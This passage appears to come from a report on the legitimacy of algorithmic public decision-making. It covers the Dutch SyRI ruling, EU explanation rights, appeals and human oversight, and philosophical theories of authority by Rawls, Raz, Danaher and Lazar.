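Robodebt continued despite hundreds of adverse decisions in individual cases. In the Netherlands, a single case overturned the legal basis of SyRI, a risk-scoring system that combined government records to look for benefit and tax fraud. The outcome did not depend on a mistake about any individual. SyRI could draw on 17 categories of data, gave points for each risk indicator, and flagged cases that scored above a cut-off.

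Under the Dutch SyRI legislation, a risk report on someone could stay on file for two years without their knowledge, because the government had no duty to tell them. Few people could therefore have challenged their own report. Instead, civil society groups and two individuals sued the Dutch state over the legislation, and a trade union federation joined them, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.

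The state told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree, but refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people would then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with private life, but held that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the interference. The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, and it could not check whether the model was biased against poor people or immigrants. The risk of bias was more serious because the state had used SyRI only in "problem" districts. The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect.

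Both governments withheld information, but in the Netherlands the court counted this against the state. Cohen and Suzor argue that the public can contest a system only if people can organise, power is divided between institutions, and independent information is available. The Dutch claimants had the first two conditions but lacked independent information.

The ruling concerned the SyRI legislation as it then stood and did not ban risk scores in general. The court did not decide whether SyRI made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. It might have upheld a law that disclosed more about the model.

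### What counts as an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2025), her credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The court responsible for enforcing this ruling then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

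According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a credit agency must describe to the customer the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few customers could understand it. It may help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

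Such comparisons can mislead if they change only one thing at a time. Suppose the benefits claimant's score would fall by 9 points if she had one job instead of three, and by 7 if she hadn't moved. Either change alone would leave her above the threshold of 70, at 73 or 75, but both together would bring her down to 66. An office that tested each fact separately could truthfully tell her that neither had changed the outcome.

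The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at risk. This protects the company from competitors who might pose as customers, but the customer may have to rely on the court or authority to notice an error she would have recognised at once.

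The right in this case concerns automated decisions, so a benefits office might argue that it doesn't apply when a caseworker makes the final choice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider in this respect, because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, as RGPD's *Article 86* quotes it, even if a person makes them. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for the main elements of the decision and the role the system played in it.

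Article 86 is narrower in other ways. AlgoSoc points out that the article applies only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation, and only to the uses listed in an annex to the Act. The annex includes public benefits and credit scoring, but a timetable for a loading bay would probably fall outside it. Article 86 also doesn't give people a right to have the decision made again, only to have it explained.

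The right in Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 86*). A few days before that date, an amending law postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a separate section, on remedies (European Commission, *Article 86*), so it is debatable whether the postponement affects it. Even if it doesn't, a benefits office may struggle to give a useful explanation before December 2027, because until then its contractor doesn't have to supply the documentation that the Act will require.

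### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board shows how much review a private company can offer. In 2020 it began hearing appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it publishes the reasons for its decisions. Meta has promised to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its advice on policy.

Some rulings have reached beyond a single post. In 2021, the Board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. But it found that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension, and gave the company six months to choose a penalty within its rules. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The Board receives hundreds of thousands of appeals a year and issues full rulings on a few dozen.

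Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that review of this kind can help justify how a platform moderates speech, but not its power to do so. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who similarly argues that even when companies follow fair procedures, their authority doesn't come from the consent of the people they govern. The Board can hold Meta to its rules, though neither the Board nor the public wrote them.

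### How appeals feel and whether they work

Being able to appeal a decision does not necessarily make people feel better about it. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), by Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, tested several designs for appeals against content moderation. None made the decisions seem fairer or gave people a greater sense of control than having no appeal at all. Many participants used their appeals, which were meant for contesting outcomes, to question the purpose of moderation or the use of automation.

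Yurrita and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They showed 267 people a scenario about a loan application. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when applicants could contest the decision, but human oversight had no detectable effect. The two studies' settings were too different to say why the results diverge, and participants in the loan study had no real loan at stake. Neither study measured whether appeals corrected mistakes, and an appeal process could seem fair while leaving most errors in place.

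The evidence on human reviewers is also mixed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He warned that having a human in the process can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

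But reviewers did catch mistakes in a natural experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on a child-abuse hotline saw a risk score for each case, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They could compare the score with what they had heard on the call and with other records, which a caseworker who sees only "82" can't do. Australia's tribunal members could also look beyond the department's calculation, to the person's earnings and the law.

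Even excellent reviewers can correct only the cases they see. Suppose the benefits office wrongly suspends 1,000 claims, 50 of those claimants appeal, and reviewers restore 45 of the payments. The reviewers decided 90% of the appeals correctly, but 955 people still don't have their money. The office would find more mistakes by also reviewing a random sample of uncontested suspensions.

### When agents settle a matter in seconds

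The shops' agents agreed on the five o'clock lorry before any resident could have read a notice or objected. Several ways exist to preserve some chance of a challenge, and each has a drawback.

| Method | At the loading bay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A new timetable starts 48 hours after a notice goes up in the stairwell, and an objection pauses it | Shops lose last-minute slots, and one resident can hold up everyone |
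| Reversal | A resident can have an early slot cancelled until six the evening before | Hauliers charge more for bookings that may fall through |
| Compensation | The bakery pays every flat for each early lorry | Someone has to put a price on lost sleep |
| Sampled review | A person checks some of the timetables each month | Most harmful timetables stay in force |

Delay is often less disruptive than it sounds, because software can plan deliveries much faster than lorries can make them. If the agents settle Monday's timetable on Thursday, the residents can have three days to object without holding up any deliveries. Delay does far more harm when the value of a deal depends on speed, as it does when an agent is buying the last seat on a flight.

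Reversal suits decisions whose effects people can undo. A cancelled booking is easy to replace if nobody has relied on it. But a bakery may have got its delivery slot by giving a pharmacy a different one, so cancelling one delivery can disrupt several. Other effects are permanent, such as a lost night's sleep or what an agent's operator learned from a confidential file.

If the bakery has to compensate residents, the amount determines which slot it chooses. Suppose the early slot saves it €20 and ten flats must be paid. At €5 a flat it will choose a later slot, but at €1 it will keep the early one. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished between two kinds of rule. Under a *property rule*, others can take what belongs to someone only at a price she accepts. Under a *liability rule*, they can take it without asking if they pay a price that an outsider sets.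 Compensation therefore replaces the residents' right to refuse with a right to payment.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions can uncover harm that nobody has complained about. Suppose a company's scheduling agents issue 10,000 timetables a month, 1% of them cause serious harm, and staff check 200 at random, which takes about 67 hours at 20 minutes each. The chance that the sample includes at least one harmful timetable is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%, but on average it will include only 2 of the 100. If only one timetable in 1,000 is harmful, the chance of including any falls to about 18%.

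The sample can therefore reveal a common fault in the agents' rules, but it does little to help the people already affected. Reviewers also have to look beyond the agents' records, which would show three satisfied shops and no residents. A sensible combination would use delay where harm can't be undone, reversal in most other cases, and sampling to find faults that produce no complaints.

### Can a good appeal replace consent?

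The benefits claimant never consented to the score and can't take her claim elsewhere, so an appeal may be the most control she can realistically get. The philosopher Philip Pettit, on whom Cohen and Suzor draw, considers this kind of control central to democracy. Citizens can't approve every decision in advance, but they can challenge those that ignore the public interest, for example through courts and ombudsmen. On this view, people are protected from arbitrary power if they can challenge it effectively, whether or not they agreed to it.

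This is a good argument for appeals, but it doesn't make them a form of consent. A surgeon who operates without permission has wronged the patient even if an excellent complaints board compensates her the next day. Appeals also require effort from people who may have little time or money, so someone who doesn't appeal hasn't necessarily consented.

A successful appeal usually shows that the decider broke its own rules, but it doesn't show that the appellant accepts those rules or that the decider had the right to make them. Suppose the management company appoints a fair-minded complaints panel, which moves the lorry to seven. The residents can sleep, but they had to ask a panel chosen by the company to limit a power they never gave the company.

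The benefits office is in a stronger position because it can cite benefits law. A good appeals process can keep the office within that law and correct many of its mistakes, but it can't show what makes the law legitimate.

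## Legitimacy as a right to decide: public reason, democracy and good results

When the benefits office cites benefits law, it relies on parliament's right to make that law. It also assumes that the law covers a contractor's fraud score, which few members of parliament may have had in mind when they voted. Philosophers who write about this kind of right have mostly been thinking of states. Stone and Mittelstadt asked whether their theories also work for automated decision systems, using three questions about power that they took from Lazar:

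- *Who* is entitled to hold it? For example, why does a magistrate set a defendant's bail, and not the defendant's neighbour?
- *How* may they use it? The answer covers matters such as consistency, accuracy and the chance to appeal.
- *What* may they use it for? Catching fraud is an acceptable purpose, while punishing the government's critics is not.

Normative legitimacy, the right to decide, is about the "who" question. (Lazar himself calls this right "authority" and uses "legitimacy" for the "how" question.)

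### Whether skill gives anyone a right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt describe an investor with an excellent record whose friend spends impulsively and likes risky investments. The investor cares about her friend and would manage her friend's money better, but this doesn't entitle her to take charge of it. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that accuracy, fairness, efficiency and expertise can't establish who has the right to decide, because these qualities describe how well someone uses power. If they were enough, a company could acquire a right to decide people's cases just by building a good model.

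The example is not quite a fair test, because the savings belong to the friend and the investor would be interfering with someone else's property. Benefits are public money, and somebody has to decide who gets them. But suppose a stranger walks into the benefits office and spends a week deciding claims, all of them correctly. Her skill wouldn't make her a caseworker, and the office would have to decide the claims again or adopt her decisions as its own. Stone and Mittelstadt's conclusion therefore seems right even when the decision isn't about someone's property.

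Skill can't create a right to decide, but it is a good reason to appoint someone, and a law can make it a condition of the appointment. If the council permits only software that wrongly flags fewer than 20 in every 1,000 honest claimants, an office whose model misses this limit exceeds its powers and can lose its right to decide.

A good purpose can also justify a particular use of power by someone with no right to it. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, where the regime was illegitimate but preventing murder was a strong enough reason for it to enforce the law against murder. Similarly, an unauthorized fraud check might be justified for a week to stop a gang that is stealing millions. Claimants could accept this and still demand that someone with proper authority take over.

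### Public reason

The American philosopher John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Reasonable people, in his sense, propose only rules they would accept themselves, and they recognise that thoughtful people can disagree about morality and politics. They therefore justify the constitution to each other with *public reasons*, which draw on common sense, widely shared beliefs and uncontroversial science. For example, "shop workers need a regular day off" is a public reason for closing shops on Sundays, but "the Bible forbids work on Sundays" is not.

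Reuben Binns, who studies the ethics of computing, suggested in 2018 that public reason could also limit algorithmic decisions. When an operator and the people it judges disagree, they could look for reasons that both sides can accept. Suppose the claimant asks why moving house raised her fraud score. If the operator says it found more fraud among people who move often, she could ask to see the evidence. But the operator couldn't expect her to accept "People like you can't be trusted" as a reason.

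Stone and Mittelstadt think public reason will not settle the details of such a system. Rawls required it only for fundamental matters, such as equal political rights and freedom of speech, on which citizens share enough beliefs to reach an answer. The designers of a model have to settle much narrower questions, such as how to trade one kind of mistake against another.

Consider a model that predicts whether defendants will offend if released before trial. A *false positive* is someone the model flags who wouldn't have offended. A *false negative* is someone it clears who then offends. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would offend if released, and that the court detains everyone the model flags. The table compares two possible cut-offs.

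| Outcome | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have offended | 150 | 100 |
| Detained, would not have offended (false positives) | 150 | 50 |
| Released and offends (false negatives) | 50 | 100 |
| Released and does not offend | 650 | 750 |

The lenient cut-off keeps 100 more harmless people out of jail, but 50 more people go on to offend. Both cut-offs use the same evidence, and each applies equally to everyone. The choice between them depends on how a month in jail compares with being the victim of an offence, and on disputed facts such as what detention does to people's jobs, health and families. Reasonable people can disagree about these questions, and they share no belief that would prove one of them wrong.

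Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions. The first is that people in the same profession may share enough beliefs to agree on details. For example, a hospital's radiologists might all accept that missing a tumour is worse than ordering a needless second scan. The second comes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that some systems now influence major institutions so much that they belong to the basic structure of society, where Rawls thought public reasons would be sufficient. This exception seems too broad, because even if a pretrial score may well belong to the basic structure, its operators still have to pick a cut-off, and belonging to that structure doesn't make the choice easier.

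Public reason is more useful for ruling options out than for choosing one. No public reason would support a stricter cut-off for members of one religion, and "the supplier set it that way" isn't a reason for any cut-off. That still leaves a range of acceptable cut-offs, and someone needs the right to choose among them.

### Democratic authorization

On a democratic view, people get the right to decide through a process in which everyone has equal influence. Stone and Mittelstadt draw here on philosophers such as Niko Kolodny. The objection to power is that some people decide while others have to live with the result, which makes them unequal. It can't just be that power limits people's freedom, because any set of shared rules does that. Equal influence removes the inequality by making each person as able as any other to affect the outcome.

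Millions of people can't vote on every system that makes decisions about them, but if they elect representatives, the representatives have far more influence than the voters. Kolodny's answer is to make representatives accountable to the public by letting voters choose them in free and fair elections, choose between the policies they promise to carry out, and contest what they do in office. This requires clear proposals and access to the information voters need to judge those proposals.

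Another worry is that voters and politicians don't understand the technology. Stone and Mittelstadt answer with the example of insurance. Laws and regulations determine who can sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and what counts as discrimination, and insurers set each driver's premium within those limits. Legislatures and regulators could likewise set limits for automated systems and leave technical decisions to experts.

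The city council could do this for the benefits score. It could permit fraud-scoring software for two years, require the office to publish error rates for different groups, and cap wrongful suspensions at 20 per 1,000 honest claims. A statistician could then look for the threshold that catches the most fraud without exceeding the cap. This would supply the authorization that was missing from the decision register when the manager chose a threshold of 70.

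The arrangement works only if the council makes the value judgements itself. Suppose 2% of claims were fraudulent and the council asked only for "an accurate model". A program that never flagged anyone would be right 98% of the time but would catch no fraud. To improve on it, the statistician would have to decide how many honest claimants the office may suspend for each fraud it catches, which is a moral choice. Stone and Mittelstadt's own example of false positives and false negatives shows how easily such a choice can be mistaken for a technical one.

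Equal influence can also leave claimants with little protection. If 3% of the city's voters claim housing benefit, the other 97% can outvote them on every detail of the score, although they have much less at stake. Angell and Huseby object to equal votes for this reason. One response combines the two grounds covered so far. Public reason would protect certain rights, such as a hearing before a payment stops, and the vote would settle the rest. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this kind of combination, since they reserve public reason for constitutional essentials.

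### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

Himmelreich doubts that AI creates a new demand for democratic approval. In *Against "democratizing AI"* (2023), as Stone and Mittelstadt report it, he argues that AI operates within systems that are already coercive, or doesn't make coercion more pervasive. A criminal court, for example, needs legitimacy whether or not its judges use software. A public vote on the software may add nothing if the court is already legitimate, and won't make it legitimate if it isn't.

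Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new relation of power needs its own justification even if nobody faces more coercion. A court that uses COMPAS may detain no more people than before, but Northpointe now influences whom it detains. Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that if Northpointe's chief executive tells its engineers to use one definition of fairness instead of another, the instruction could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures or courts.

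This is a good reply for contractors that make choices of their own, but not for every supplier. The firm that prints the benefits office's forms also plays a part in the process, but it hardly needs a democratic mandate. The scoring contractor differs from the printer because its choice of factors and weights changes who gets paid. When software only speeds up a decision that officials would have made on the same grounds, Himmelreich's view seems right.

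The practical disagreement is small. Himmelreich suggests relying on existing legislatures and regulators, which Stone and Mittelstadt support. Holding a separate public process for each system would also favour people with time to spare. If a city ran 50 systems and held a two-hour meeting on each every year, a resident who wanted a say in all of them would spend 100 hours a year in meetings.

Ordinary elections have a milder version of the same problem, because money and education give some citizens more influence than others. Himmelreich notes that equal influence requires a society in which everyone has the resources to take part, and no existing society meets that standard. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect process can still confer some of it. This is plausible. They also say that some processes are too unequal to confer any legitimacy, but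 they don't give courts or regulators a clear test for identifying them.

### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks whether anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority is legitimate if it helps people act on reasons they already have. For example, a walker lost in fog already has a reason to avoid a cliff. If she is more likely to avoid it by following a guide's directions than by trusting her own sense of direction, the guide has authority over her route.

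Raz's account has several parts:

- *Dependence thesis*: the authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- *Normal justification thesis*: those people act on their reasons better by following the directives than by following their own judgement.
- *Independence condition*: the matter is one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself.
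- *Pre-emption thesis*: when the conditions hold, the directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons it covers. She shouldn't treat it as just one more reason to weigh.

Raz can use the independence condition to explain why the investor has no right to take over her friend's finances. The investor would make her friend richer, but people can have good reason to run their own financial lives, even badly. Raz can therefore deny the investor that right and still hold that results can ground authority.

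The service conception seems at first to favour accurate machines. Suppose a caseworker working alone gets 150 of every 1,000 claims wrong, and a model gets 50 wrong. If she looks at the model's answer but keeps her own whenever they disagree, she will still make 150 mistakes. If she always follows the model, she will make 50. She wants to pay honest claimants and stop fraud, so she acts on her own reasons better by letting the model replace her judgement.

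But in *Against Deference to Authority*, Quigley argues that good results don't justify complete deference, because people would do better with an automatic habit of obeying the state that they can break when necessary. The same reasoning applies to the caseworker. Suppose 20 of the model's 50 mistakes are obvious from the file, for example because it has merged two people with the same name. If she overrules the model only when she thinks she sees an obvious mistake, and she corrects all 20 but wrongly overrules it five times, the total falls to 35.

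The model's authority can also vary from one group to another, which an average accuracy figure would not show. The model might judge 97% of claimants with a single job correctly, but only 70% of those with several. If the caseworker judges 85% of each group correctly, she should defer to the model only for the first group.

A harder problem is that the model gives the claimant no instructions. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's theory to governments and separates two kinds of authority. A *theoretical* authority, such as a weather forecaster, gives people reasons to believe something. A *practical* authority, such as a harbour master who closes the port, gives them reasons to act. A score of 82 is at most a reason to believe that a claim is probably fraudulent.

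*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and law-making, also points out that authority always covers particular people and has a particular scope. The model may deserve authority over the caseworker's beliefs about fraud without having any over the claimant, who doesn't act on her own reasons any better when the office stops her rent money. Arguably, she also has reason to support a benefits scheme that pays the right people, and accurate checks serve that reason. This gives some support to the scheme and the office that runs it, but doesn't establish the model's authority over her.

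### Knowing that the machine is better

Raz also requires that people be able to know when an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, takes this to mean being able to form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy, and sees the requirement as a weakness in Raz's theory. For an opaque model, the requirement is less demanding than it sounds. A patient can rely on a drug that has worked in trials without knowing why it works, and a caseworker could rely on a model's record in the same way.

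*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a 2026 paper on whether a superintelligent AI could have a role in government, identifies a limit to this approach. On its interpretation of Raz, people don't need to understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to evaluate its performance independently. If a system became so much more capable than people that they could no longer tell its good decisions from bad ones, they couldn't confirm that following it served them.

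Much simpler systems can have a similar problem. A court can count how many of the defendants it released went on to offend, but it can't observe what those it detained would have done. The benefits office, by contrast, could thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims, whatever their scores, and see how often the model was right. Until it does, nobody can know that the model gets only 50 in 1,000 wrong.

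The service conception also fits democracy awkwardly. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. Suppose a traffic engineer knows that her town council has set the speed limit on one road slightly too low. She might do better by following her own judgement, but most people would say that the limit still binds her because the council had the right to set it. If a computer program chose better speed limits than the council, the council would have reason to consult it, but the program still wouldn't have the right to set them.

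Estlund calls the opposite inference, that people who know better are therefore entitled to rule, the "expert/boss fallacy". The best-known argument against government by algorithm starts from Estlund's criticism of this inference.

### Danaher's argument against algocracy

Estlund set out an argument for *epistocracy*, rule by those who know best, in order to resist it. Danaher reconstructs it in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), roughly as follows:

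1. There are standards for judging whether political decisions are good ones, independent of the procedure that produced them.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which decisions meet those standards.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when these people have all or most of the power.
4. Therefore, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when an elite of this kind is in charge.

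Estlund resists the conclusion because procedures must also be justifiable to the people under them, in terms those people can understand. Even an expert who is always right may be unable to meet this requirement, because she may know more than she can explain.

Danaher applies the same objection to software. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He doesn't mean a robot takeover, and he doesn't intend the word as an insult. People might favour such a system for the same reason they might favour experts, because it seems to know better. He numbers his own argument from 5:

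5. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
6. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
7. Therefore, reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of decision-making.

Premise 5 rests on what Danaher calls a mixed view of legitimacy, on which both results and procedures matter. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedures mattered, a respectful process that reliably led to terrible decisions would be beyond criticism. On a mixed view, people's poor understanding of a system counts against its legitimacy, but very good results can count in its favour.

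Danaher illustrates premise 6 with Amazon's warehouses. Software assigns each item to any free shelf, rather than keeping books with books, and then plots a route for the worker who collects it. Workers know the company does this to save space, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that people could become just as dependent on software for public decisions, through a series of steps that each look like an improvement.

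Danaher argues that respecting people as equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors a system uses, though not every technical detail. If taxpayers know that software picks out likely tax evaders but not which factors it uses, he thinks their understanding is too rough. He expects systems that people can examine to be difficult to build, because companies and governments have reasons for secrecy, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers can't always interpret, and each new program works on top of many others. If the real power lies with the programmers, that doesn't reassure him, because it is rule by experts again.

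Premise 6 is an empirical claim, and it isn't true of every system. A scoring table with ten published factors can be easier to understand than a caseworker's hunch, and WeBuildAI gave some people a part in decisions that staff used to make alone. Danaher's argument is therefore much stronger against secret or uninterpretable models than against software in general.

Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of these systems. Software can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar he cites, argues that it could also protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, although Danaher notes that programmers can build the same bias into code. He considers ways to keep people involved, such as human review, and doubts that any one would be enough, though several together might be.

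### Whether opacity is the real problem

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher's argument is too simple, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of rulers' duties to the public or of the public's rights. For example, if a minister hides why she cancelled a hospital, voters can't hold her to account, and she has failed in a duty to them.

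Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant way. If so, the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to them, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs new arguments.

The first half of this is persuasive. Nobody objects to an opaque lottery machine if its draws are fair, because its operators don't owe anyone a reason for the numbers drawn. The second half matters less for existing systems, because people and organisations still run them. The benefits office has the same duties to the claimant after it buys the software as before. If it can no longer explain its decisions, the office itself has failed in those duties. Volkov's conclusion would apply more directly to a system that governed with no responsible person or body behind it.

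*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe the people they judge a duty of consideration, which concerns both what they believe about a person and how they act on it. This may be the duty that an opaque system violates. It could explain why the caseworker's suspension was wrong even if the score was correct. She had sixty files to clear and relied on a number she didn't understand, so nobody at the office really considered the claim.

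### Duties of explanation

Lazar agrees that explanations matter because of what the powerful owe to others, but he thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole. Power over people has to meet a *publicity requirement*: a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the people governing her have the right to do so and are following proper procedures.

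Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter she didn't drop. The constable can't prove his appointment, so she has no more reason to obey him than to obey any other stranger. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority but failed. He similarly argues that consent can't serve its purpose if nobody else can find out about it.

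The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends publicity on grounds of equality. People disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests, so institutions must treat citizens as equals in a way that citizens can see. This means that officials should give reasons that connect a decision to the law and the facts of the case, and that the people affected should have access to those reasons. It doesn't require full transparency, since a court can close a hearing to protect a child.

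A fraud score fits this standard badly. A payslip that contradicts the claimant's form is a fact about her case that gives the office a reason to suspect her. A score of 82 means only that her file resembles those of other people, some of whom committed fraud. The score may be a sensible reason to look more closely, but the office can't point to anything she did if it suspends her on the score alone.

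Lazar thinks citizens need explanations that let them judge whether a model's operators are using power properly, but don't need to know how the model works internally. The table shows how his requirements might apply to the benefits score.

| What citizens should be able to check | What the office would explain |
|---|---|
| It applies the right rules | What benefits law says, and how the contractor turned it into code |
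| It uses appropriate evidence | Which records trained the model, and which ones it consults |
| It treats like cases alike | What happens to the score when only an irrelevant fact changes, such as the claimant's race |
| It is robust | How often a small change in the data, or an equally good model, would reverse a decision |
| Someone is accountable | Which people chose the factors, the model and the threshold |
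| Each decider has authority | The chain of authorizations from the voters to the contractor |

Some of these checks are harder than they look. Changing the field marked "race" may not change a discriminatory model's score, because the model can often infer race from a person's postcode or job history. The check on authority can show that nobody authorized the decider. Lazar's example is copyright enforcement by platforms. Platforms can be liable for pirated material that they don't take down promptly, so they have a financial reason to remove too much. In his view, they are rewriting copyright law without the authority to do so.

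Lazar also connects explanations with self-government. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope might do well by luck, but she has less control of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are good. He thinks a community that relies on models it can't understand is in a similar position.

Many people would still choose a medical treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine has three features that make this reasonable: researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get well. Pretrial detention usually lacks all three. The benefits office perhaps has only the first and part of the third, since it can check a sample of claims and shares some of the claimant's interests. His reply also suggests that people could reasonably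 accept some opacity if an office tested its model and published the results.

Others object that human decisions are just as opaque, because people often invent their reasons afterwards. Lazar answers that institutions can explain a decision without knowing what anyone was thinking. A caseworker can say which documents she had, which rule she applied and who gave her the job. Lazar wants mostly the same information about software.

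Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. The Dutch government and the police in North Rhine-Westphalia both said that people who knew how their systems worked would game them. Lazar thinks explanations are owed to the community, so he would let elected representatives receive them in a secure setting, as they might for military secrets. A council committee with its own statisticians could examine the fraud model this way without publishing its factors. The claimant would have to rely on the committee's judgement of the system, and would still need an explanation of her own before she could challenge the suspension.

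## Legitimacy as public acceptance: theories and experiments

Even if the council committee examines the fraud model and publicly reports that the office is using it properly, claimants may still believe that the office has no right to score them. They might just as easily trust a model that nobody authorized. Descriptive legitimacy concerns these beliefs. Social scientists have several theories about where these beliefs come from, and researchers have recently tested how they change when software takes part in a decision.

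### Belief, rules and fair treatment

Weber held that every system of authority rests on a belief that gives prestige to whoever exercises it. People may believe in a tradition, in a leader's exceptional gifts, or in the propriety of rules and offices. The benefits office depends on the third kind of belief, since most claimants have never met the caseworker but assume that someone in her job has the right to decide their claims. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum, whom Stone and Mittelstadt cite, thinks Weber knew he was only describing beliefs, and that later readers blurred the difference between power that people think is rightful and power that is actually rightful.

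The political theorist David Beetham argued that legitimacy depends on more than belief. In his account, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that beliefs shared by the powerful and the people subject to them justify those rules, and that those people show consent through their actions. An opinion poll therefore gives only part of the evidence. If the benefits office breaks its own rules on suspensions, its legitimacy is weaker in Beetham's sense, even if most of the city has never noticed. Some actions are also weak evidence of consent. A claimant who applies for money she needs, for example, has done little to endorse the office.

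Mark Suchman, who studied organisations, defined legitimacy in a way that covers companies as well as governments. In his sense, an organisation is legitimate if people generally perceive or assume that its actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by their society's norms. Because an assumption is enough, a bank can be legitimate to customers who have never wondered how it scores them.

The psychologist Tom Tyler defined legitimacy more narrowly, as a felt obligation to obey an authority whether or not one benefits. His research is the main source for the idea that fair procedure makes people accept decisions that go against them. *Governing algorithmic decisions*, by Waldman and Martin, reports his finding that even people who came out worse off were willing to comply if they thought the process was fair. They cared about having a chance to speak, and about whether the authority was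 neutral, treated them with respect and explained its decisions. A driver might accept a speeding fine more readily from an officer who listens and shows her the reading than from one who just hands her the ticket.

The same system can be legitimate under one of these definitions but not another. People may find a music app's recommendations proper without feeling obliged to follow them. Two surveys of "perceived legitimacy" may therefore have measured different beliefs.

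### Input, throughput and output

Many of the experiments divide legitimacy into types that political scientists developed to study the European Union. Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input* legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from *output* legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt added *throughput* legitimacy, which depends on the quality of the process in between, such as whether it is open and accountable.

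Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) used this division in *With AI through the energy crisis?* to study how Germans judge decisions about where to build wind turbines. The table shows what they asked people to rate from 1 to 5.

| Type of legitimacy | What it concerns | What participants rated |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Who takes part | Whether people like them could influence the process and contribute opinions, and whether all citizens could take part |
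| Throughput | How the decision is made | Whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate |
| Output: goals | What the decision achieves | Whether it would expand wind power, secure the energy supply and find a fair compromise with residents |
| Output: favourability | Whether people like the decision | Whether they accepted it, agreed with it and were satisfied with it |

In the questions about throughput, respondents judge the process without giving their reasons. Someone could call a process satisfactory because she likes wind turbines, without having any view on how open it was.

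### When people keep the final decision

Lünich and colleagues recruited 1,205 people whose ages, genders and education matched those of the German population. Some read that an AI system would propose sites for wind turbines, using data that included local acceptance of wind power. Others read that a citizens' council would propose them. In both versions, a regional authority would make the final decision.

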